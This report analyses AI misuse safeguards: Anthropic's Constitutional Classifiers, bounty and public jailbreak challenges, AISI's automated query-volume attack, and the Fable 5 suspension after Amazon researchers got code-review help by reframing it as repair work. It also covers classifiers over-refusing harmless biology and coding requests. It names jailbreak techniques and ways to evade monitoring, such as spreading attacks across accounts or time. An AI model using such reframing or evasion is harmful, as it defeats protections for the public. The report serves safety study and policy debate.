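Verification makes that monitoring easier, because the company knows what the user is supposed to be doing. By default, Anthropic's programme covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent research that follows the rules of a bug bounty. If a hospital's security team starts probing a foreign bank, Anthropic does not have to guess whether this is a penetration test, because it approved the team only to protect the hospital. GTG-1002's operators never had to name a client that anyone could check.

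## Constitutional Classifiers and the tests against them

Most people who use a chatbot never apply for verified access, so companies also have to block dangerous requests from users they know nothing about. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, which it designed to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has paid outsiders to attack several versions and published the results, which show what such classifiers can do more clearly than the information most companies release.

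### From a list of rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list must include permitted content so that the classifier learns not to block everything that mentions a chemical.

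An AI model without refusal training then writes and answers many requests that fit each item on the list. The developers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and add harmless requests written by contractors. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to learn from.

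The developers use this material to train two classifiers, both of which are language models themselves. The input classifier checks the user's message before the main model answers. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the other classifier might not understand a coded reply. The output classifier checks the reply while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the software stops the reply at the first token t where

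P(whole reply is harmful, given its first t tokens) > threshold

Suppose the quiz company guarded tonight's answers this way, with a threshold of 0.8. A revision sheet on African rivers might score 0.1 during its introduction and 0.5 when it reached the longest rivers. If the score rose to 0.9 as the sheet began to reveal the answer, the text would stop there. The player would keep the harmless part and would not have to wait for the classifier to check the whole sheet.

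The classifier has to learn to make this judgement early, although each training example has only one label, for the complete reply. Sharma and colleagues began by comparing its prediction after every token with that label. They gradually shifted to comparing the highest prediction so far, because in real use a single high prediction ends the reply.

### The first paid test

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

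An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports participants submitted met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

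The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial chatbot. The test therefore showed only that a very strict filter is hard to bypass.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked correctly, but a real attacker would still have received the text, so testers need to attack the whole system and not only the model.

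The scores probably overstate how much real help the participants got. Most of the best reports exploited the grading, either by toning a question down until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that scored points for their length. By contrast, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

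Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because, as Anthropic later argued about Fable 5, serious harm often takes several steps. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and for 20 steps it is about 0.004%. This calculation understates the attacker's chances, because someone who fails at one step can try again or look in a textbook. Willison's objection is strongest for an expert stuck on a single step, who may need only a partial jailbreak.

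### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and had a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too small an increase to rule out chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Mistaken refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

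People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype classifiers, which refused 44% of traffic. The version with the low refusal rate had faced only automated attacks by the time the paper appeared.

The researchers also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the paid test, and found that nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. About 16% of the prompts got harmful answers from a model with no safeguards. This figure was low probably because participants had toned down many of the questions. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

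### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and worked for about 3,700 hours.

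Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's method was borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of an answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 altogether.

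The total of 3,700 hours is a poor measure of how long an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, because it includes the time spent by everyone who failed. The average participant spent about 11 hours. In later tests of a similar system, people who found a jailbreak that worked on every question reported spending 27 hours on average. Most people would never find one, but a talented person might find one in less than a working week.

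Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to be dangerous, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers once it understood the attack. But the time limit made the challenge harder, since a real attacker can take longer than a week.

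### What a 0.1% false-positive rate means

A filter that wrongly blocks only one harmless request in a thousand may not be accurate enough if attackers are rare.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, ten of which come from people seeking help with a weapon, and its classifier catches nine of the ten. It also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,990 requests, which is about 1,000. Of the 1,009 requests it blocks, only nine are attacks. In general,

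share of blocks that are attacks = (a × d) / (a × d + h × f)

where a is the number of attack requests, d is the share of them that the classifier detects, h is the number of harmless requests and f is the false-positive rate. Here the result is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. More than 99% of the people whose requests are blocked have done nothing wrong.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are attacks |
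|---|---|---|
| 44% (roughly the 2025 prototype) | 440,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.38% (added by the 2025 usable version) | 3,800 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% (roughly the 2026 version) | 500 | 1.8% |

A better detection rate would hardly change this. Catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise the share only from 0.9% to 1% at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Someone who makes 20 requests a day would run into a mistaken block about once every 50 days. But mistaken blocks are not spread evenly across requests. If 1% of the requests are about biology or chemistry and all the mistaken blocks fall on them, one in ten of those requests fails. The filter can therefore be close to unusable for a virologist even if almost nobody else notices it.

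The company also can't treat a single block as proof of bad intent. If it banned every blocked user, it would lose about 110 honest customers for each attacker it removed. Staff would need 84 hours a day to read all 1,009 blocked requests at five minutes each. A block is more useful as a reason to check further, and Anthropic built the next version of its classifiers on that idea.

### The 2026 successor

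Further testing showed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless alone and were recognisably harmful only when read together. These attacks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%, so an attacker who got past the classifiers would often have received worse help. Anthropic could not rely on this, because the loss varied so much between attacks that someone might find one that weakened the model little or not at all.

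The researchers first switched to a single "exchange classifier" that checks the reply together with the request. This halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks but made the safeguards 50% more expensive.

To reduce the computation needed, they split the checking into two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anyone itself. In the example of a million requests a day, a first stage that flags 5.5% of them sends 55,000 to the second stage, which might block 500. If the first stage blocked requests directly, it would block all 55,000.

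In the final design, the first stage is not a separate model at all. It is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes. The probe gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up:

P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of numbers from inside the model, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging the totals over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from setting off an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate model. That makes the probe about 21,000 times cheaper.

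The probe is also useful because it tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifier. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the two scores, giving them almost equal weight. Ball and colleagues recommended reading the model's internals, as the probe does, after they proved that an external filter much weaker than the model cannot catch every harmful prompt.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
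|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

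The reduction in computation is well established, but the evidence for improved robustness is weaker. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average. The chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%, so luck could explain part of the improvement. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. Results also depend on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

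The new design cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when Cunningham and colleagues compared it with a rebuilt version of the older design. The 87% fall that Anthropic claims compares the same 0.05%, measured over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. Because attackers are rare, nearly all of these refusals are probably false positives.

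### Fable 5 and the cost of blocking most biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company added classifiers that covered most of biology and chemistry. The *System Card* (2026) explains that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

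When one of these classifiers flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of product management, who called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative". Rerouting makes such caution easier to justify, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though a worse one. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. The remainder, up to 5%, is far more than the share of requests that the earlier classifiers refused, even allowing for the fact that a session contains many requests and that Fable's classifiers also cover other subjects.

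Biology is difficult to safeguard because so much of it is dual use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker could pass off a weapons project as medical research, much as GTG-1002's operators passed off their hacking as security testing.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for these classifiers with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifiers. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests that triggered a switch to another model by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Because the classifiers are trained from a written list, Anthropic could change what they block in weeks.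 The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether, or by how much, the change weakened protection.

The classifiers still largely block virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises professional biologists not to rely on the Fable models for now. It also warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may lose access to Fable because of a web page they never saw.

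Scientists, like security professionals, can legitimately get around these limits by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says they can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes similar access for selected institutions, and says the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers.

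### Detecting an attack by its volume

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Xander Davies, who works on the tests, said in a talk that the team had broken every model it tried, but that some had become much harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks* compares a model that took about ten minutes to break with one released six months later that took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the difference to deliberate investment in classifiers and training, not to the greater intelligence of newer models. The protection covers only the subjects that companies invest in. On one model, finding a jailbreak took around five hours for biological misuse and around ten minutes for other harmful requests.

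In 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack cost a few hundred dollars per system but needed about 660,000 queries to one and 800,000 to the other. The result may not cover Anthropic's 2026 design, because AISI identifies the Anthropic system only as the one that had withstood 3,700 hours of attacks in the public challenge.

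Each query costs about a twentieth of a cent, which is too little to deter attackers. The number of queries is a much better basis for defence because it is hard to hide. Sending 660,000 queries in a month means sending about 15 a minute, day and night. AISI therefore recommends monitoring across sessions, which it calls "batch-level" monitoring, and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot take earlier attempts into account.

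Base rates make a single block weak evidence of an attack, but repeated blocks can reveal one. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sent 660,000 harmless requests would be blocked about 660 times. If the company blocked even a tenth of an attacker's 660,000 queries, there would be 66,000 blocks. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that would still be about 66 blocks in 660 requests for each account, while ordinary accounts sending that many requests would average less than one.

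A count is not enough to identify an attacker, though, because the virologist whose biology requests fail one time in ten would have the same record as each of those 1,000 accounts. A reviewer would have to compare what the accounts were asking. A scientist's questions change as the work progresses, while trial and error tends to produce many similar requests. Similar requests are even more suspicious when they come from hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers.

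AISI ran its test on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. An attacker would therefore have needed a steady supply of new accounts. The skill required is another obstacle for now. AISI spent months developing the test, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI warned both companies before publishing and withheld some details, and both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

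Companies can also make probing harder or less informative. Fable 5 launched with an invisible safeguard against helping other developers build leading models, but Anthropic made it visible within days. Willison quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards can be probed and so take longer to make robust. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but it also means honest users don't know they are getting worse answers. Anthropic conceded that hiding this one had been the wrong choice.

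Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 660,000 requests of 500 tokens each would cost at least $3,300. That is ten times what AISI spent testing Anthropic's classifiers, but a serious group could still afford it. Honest users also pay for mistaken blocks, which is presumably why Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where mistakes are rarest.

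Monitoring across requests also requires the company to keep records. Since Fable 5's launch, Anthropic has required all customers of its most capable models, including businesses, to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. An attacker could spread an attack over more than 30 days, but 660,000 queries over a year would still come to about 1,800 a day.

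## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will get past its classifiers. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everybody. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to measure its severity.

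### From release to return

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it was too good at finding software flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 9 June, the company released two models with similar abilities, both built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

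More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This is only modestly reassuring, because contestants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge worked for longer in total and found one only near the end. Anthropic also disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards during a brief first round of testing. Anthropic could still correctly say that nobody had completed one, but the Institute might well have done so with more time.

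At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Willison, whose script tried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59pm.

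The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the directive. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it stood to lose money from a suspension.

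Two weeks of talks and testing followed. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques that might lead to the same behaviour.

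### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion, and she has said the company was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test whether a repair has worked.

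Moussouris considers this ordinary defence work, because security teams routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She thinks removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic initially described the finding similarly, as a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that, in one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions are compatible because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop. The same script demonstrates the attack when run on unpatched software.

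Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

For these particular flaws, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, but the comparison is less informative about harder ones. A technique that gets a model to help with easy flaws might also get it to help with flaws that weaker models miss. To find out whether Amazon's technique could do this, a tester would have to try it on those harder flaws. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no such test.

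### The government's reasons

The government did not publish its reasons, and Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the national security concern. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials had reports of jailbreaks from Amazon and another researcher. They reportedly reasoned that if people in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

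Anthropic's claims made that worry reasonable. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who got past them might be able to use those abilities.

In an open letter on 15 June, dozens of security experts disputed the premise for the suspension, writing that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws compared with others they use every day. They also questioned whether the reported behaviour counted as offensive. CyberScoop notes that the restrictions did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar capabilities. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is useful evidence about what other models can do.

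Anthropic also objected to the standard that the government seemed to be using. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would, in the company's view, stop nearly all new releases. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that the White House did want every jailbreak blocked. Developers almost certainly can't meet that demand. Wolf and colleagues' theorem supports this conclusion. So does a proof published that month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, the agency that had imposed the controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains Vassilev's argument that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt.

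The government lifted the controls while Anthropic still said that complete protection was probably impossible. Either officials had demanded less than Wired reported, or they dropped the demand.

Personal friction may also have played a part. Willison quotes an Axios report in which an anonymous source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix" at Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration's open hostility to the company raised doubts about the administration's motives. He accepted that some export restrictions on AI models may be justified, but wanted Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving models. Anthropic likewise says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

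Moussouris objected on more practical grounds that attackers could simply use foreign or open-weight models. She had also seen export controls misfire. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use technology, adopted a rule on "intrusion software" so broad that it covered sharing information about flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris spent years on the US delegation that negotiated exemptions for defenders.

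### The safety margin

Anthropic says Fable 5 refused harmless work because the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request will get through.

If the quiz company's answer tonight is the Nile, it could forbid its assistant to discuss the Nile or any African geography. Under the wider rule, a player who tricks the assistant into describing the Sahara has got past the safeguard but is no closer to the answer. Anthropic calls such cases minor jailbreaks and says Amazon's technique is one of them.

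A wide margin therefore leads to more reports of jailbreaks, because there is more harmless behaviour for people to unblock. Someone who sees the model refuse a request and then comply after a change of wording has seen a safeguard fail, but can't tell from that alone whether it was guarding anything dangerous. To judge that, an outsider needs to know what the company was trying to prevent. Anthropic published a detailed list on the subject only after Fable 5's return. The list sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

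| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
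| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing fixes, investigating attacks | Allow, with any blocks counted as false positives |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Some, such as evading antivirus software, are also a regular part of defenders' work, but Anthropic prohibits them because they are common in real attacks and can do so much harm. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware or cheating in video games, though other classifiers cover some such topics.

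The boundary between the two kinds of flaw-finding is the hardest to apply. A request to check a program for security problems reads the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would spot, so a classifier may need the model's answer to distinguish them. The boundary also moves, because helping people find a type of flaw changes from high-risk to low-risk once a competitor's model can find it, even though Fable 5 itself has not changed.

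### What the margin costs

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not say by how much. Flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests do.

Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this harms the organisations that most need help, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos. She also worries that other American developers will make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar treatment. Even research into jailbreaks can trigger the classifiers. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author asked Fable 5 for recent papers on the subject and found that Opus 4.8 had replaced it.

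Her complaint about the new classifier is persuasive. Anthropic says the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Blocking it therefore added little security and made the model less useful to programmers. Anthropic may have had little choice if it needed the classifier to get Fable 5 back. The Cyber Verification Program lets vetted defenders bypass some blocks, but a programmer who just wants to debug a website is unlikely to apply.

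Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued its directive because of the earlier safeguards.

### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

A safety margin doesn't stop every jailbreak, so Anthropic also keeps records so it can look for the ones that work. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, introduced with Fable 5, covers all traffic on models at or above the level of Mythos, even from customers who use them through another company's service, according to VKTR. Anthropic promised not to train Claude on the data.

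Fable 5 was only a few days old when Amazon's report appeared, so the 30 days of stored conversations covered its entire history. Anthropic could in principle search all of them for anyone else who had used the same technique. Without stored conversations, it could only have watched for the technique from then on.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that the policy has drawbacks. Hospitals, banks and law firms, for example, often handle information that they don't want a supplier to store. In September, the company introduced an alternative for businesses called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors automatically for misuse but retains no data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Automated monitoring can catch known kinds of misuse, but if a new kind of jailbreak comes to light later, Anthropic will have no old conversations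 to search.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (no severity) to CJS-4 (critical), with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

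A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
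| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might therefore produce work that impresses a professional hacker but need a prompting expert to reproduce. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

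Scorers can raise the level above the one set by the total if they think it understates the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces a textbook example of a common database attack is CJS-0.

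Anthropic also uses Log4Shell as an example. This flaw in widely used logging software became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so someone who used a jailbroken model to discover it would have gained a large capability. If someone gets a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain and the level are both zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

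### How well the scale works

Log4Shell illustrates the principle, but it also shows how a scorer could go wrong. A model that finds a famous flaw today may have read about it in training, or it may be able to find the next flaw of that kind without help. A test on a known flaw can't show which is true, so a scorer who uses only known flaws could give a serious jailbreak a zero. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models has the same gap.

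The addition creates another problem. Suppose that each axis runs from 0 to 4, and consider three invented jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public prompt that helps slightly with many simple attacks | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| The same prompt, after a free tool catches up | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| A secret, laborious method that finds one flaw only experts could find | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

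A one-point difference in capability gain can move a jailbreak from 13 out of 16 to the bottom of the scale. People are also most likely to disagree about this axis, because the score depends on which tools and tasks they choose for the comparison. The secret method scores only 5, although it might expose software that millions of people use. Anthropic lets scorers raise the level for a severe new flaw even when the technique is narrow, so the ratings of the cases that would most alarm a government may depend on a scorer's discretion rather than the total score.

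A jailbreak's score can also rise when someone posts the jailbreak online, because its discoverability increases, or fall when someone publishes the flaw it was used to find, because the capability gain shrinks. A score is therefore valid only for the day it is calculated, and developers would need to revisit old ones.

The Resilient Cyber article draws further lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's scale. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, even though a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The government has since moved to a method that accounts for such circumstances. CJS similarly doesn't account for what the jailbroken model is connected to, although the same jailbreak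 is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The four axes also omit how likely the developer is to notice someone using the jailbreak, which matters a great deal to a company that relies on monitoring.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own models, so it would often be grading itself. The rule against lowering a total gives some protection, but a company that wants a low level can still give low scores on the axes. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the standard and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about companies grading themselves is fair.

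The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the framework grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of CJS. Backing from several rivals would make it harder for one company to bend the rules in its own favour, but developers would still be writing the standard for their own products.

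### Whether a score would have settled the dispute

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak gave no capability gain and would have scored CJS-0. Officials who accepted that score would have had little reason to restrict the model. But they could have replied that the comparison used easy flaws, and that the technique deserved a higher score until it had been tested on hard ones. The scale would not have settled this disagreement, but both sides would have known from it which experiment to run, and a few days of testing might have made some of the argument unnecessary.

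Even an agreed severity score would not have settled what the government should do about the jailbreak. Anthropic has said it would begin putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. Neither the draft nor any US law specifies the level at which officials may withdraw a model from the market. A score would also have been useless if the White House really wanted no jailbreaks at all, or if the quarrel was mainly personal.

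Anthropic has also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. This should help, but the US government had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that did not prevent the directive.

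## Two outside tests of models from the same four developers

Most of the evidence in the dispute over Fable 5 came from Anthropic or one of its investors, Amazon. Two outside organisations tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in 2026. In the spring, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got usable information for planning an attack from all four companies' chatbots. In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI tested the companies' leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of the four. The results seem contradictory because the testers were asking different questions.

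### GAO's covert tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two scenarios GAO selected with experts: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. It labelled the chatbots A to D in the published results, so readers can't tell which results belong to which company's chatbot.

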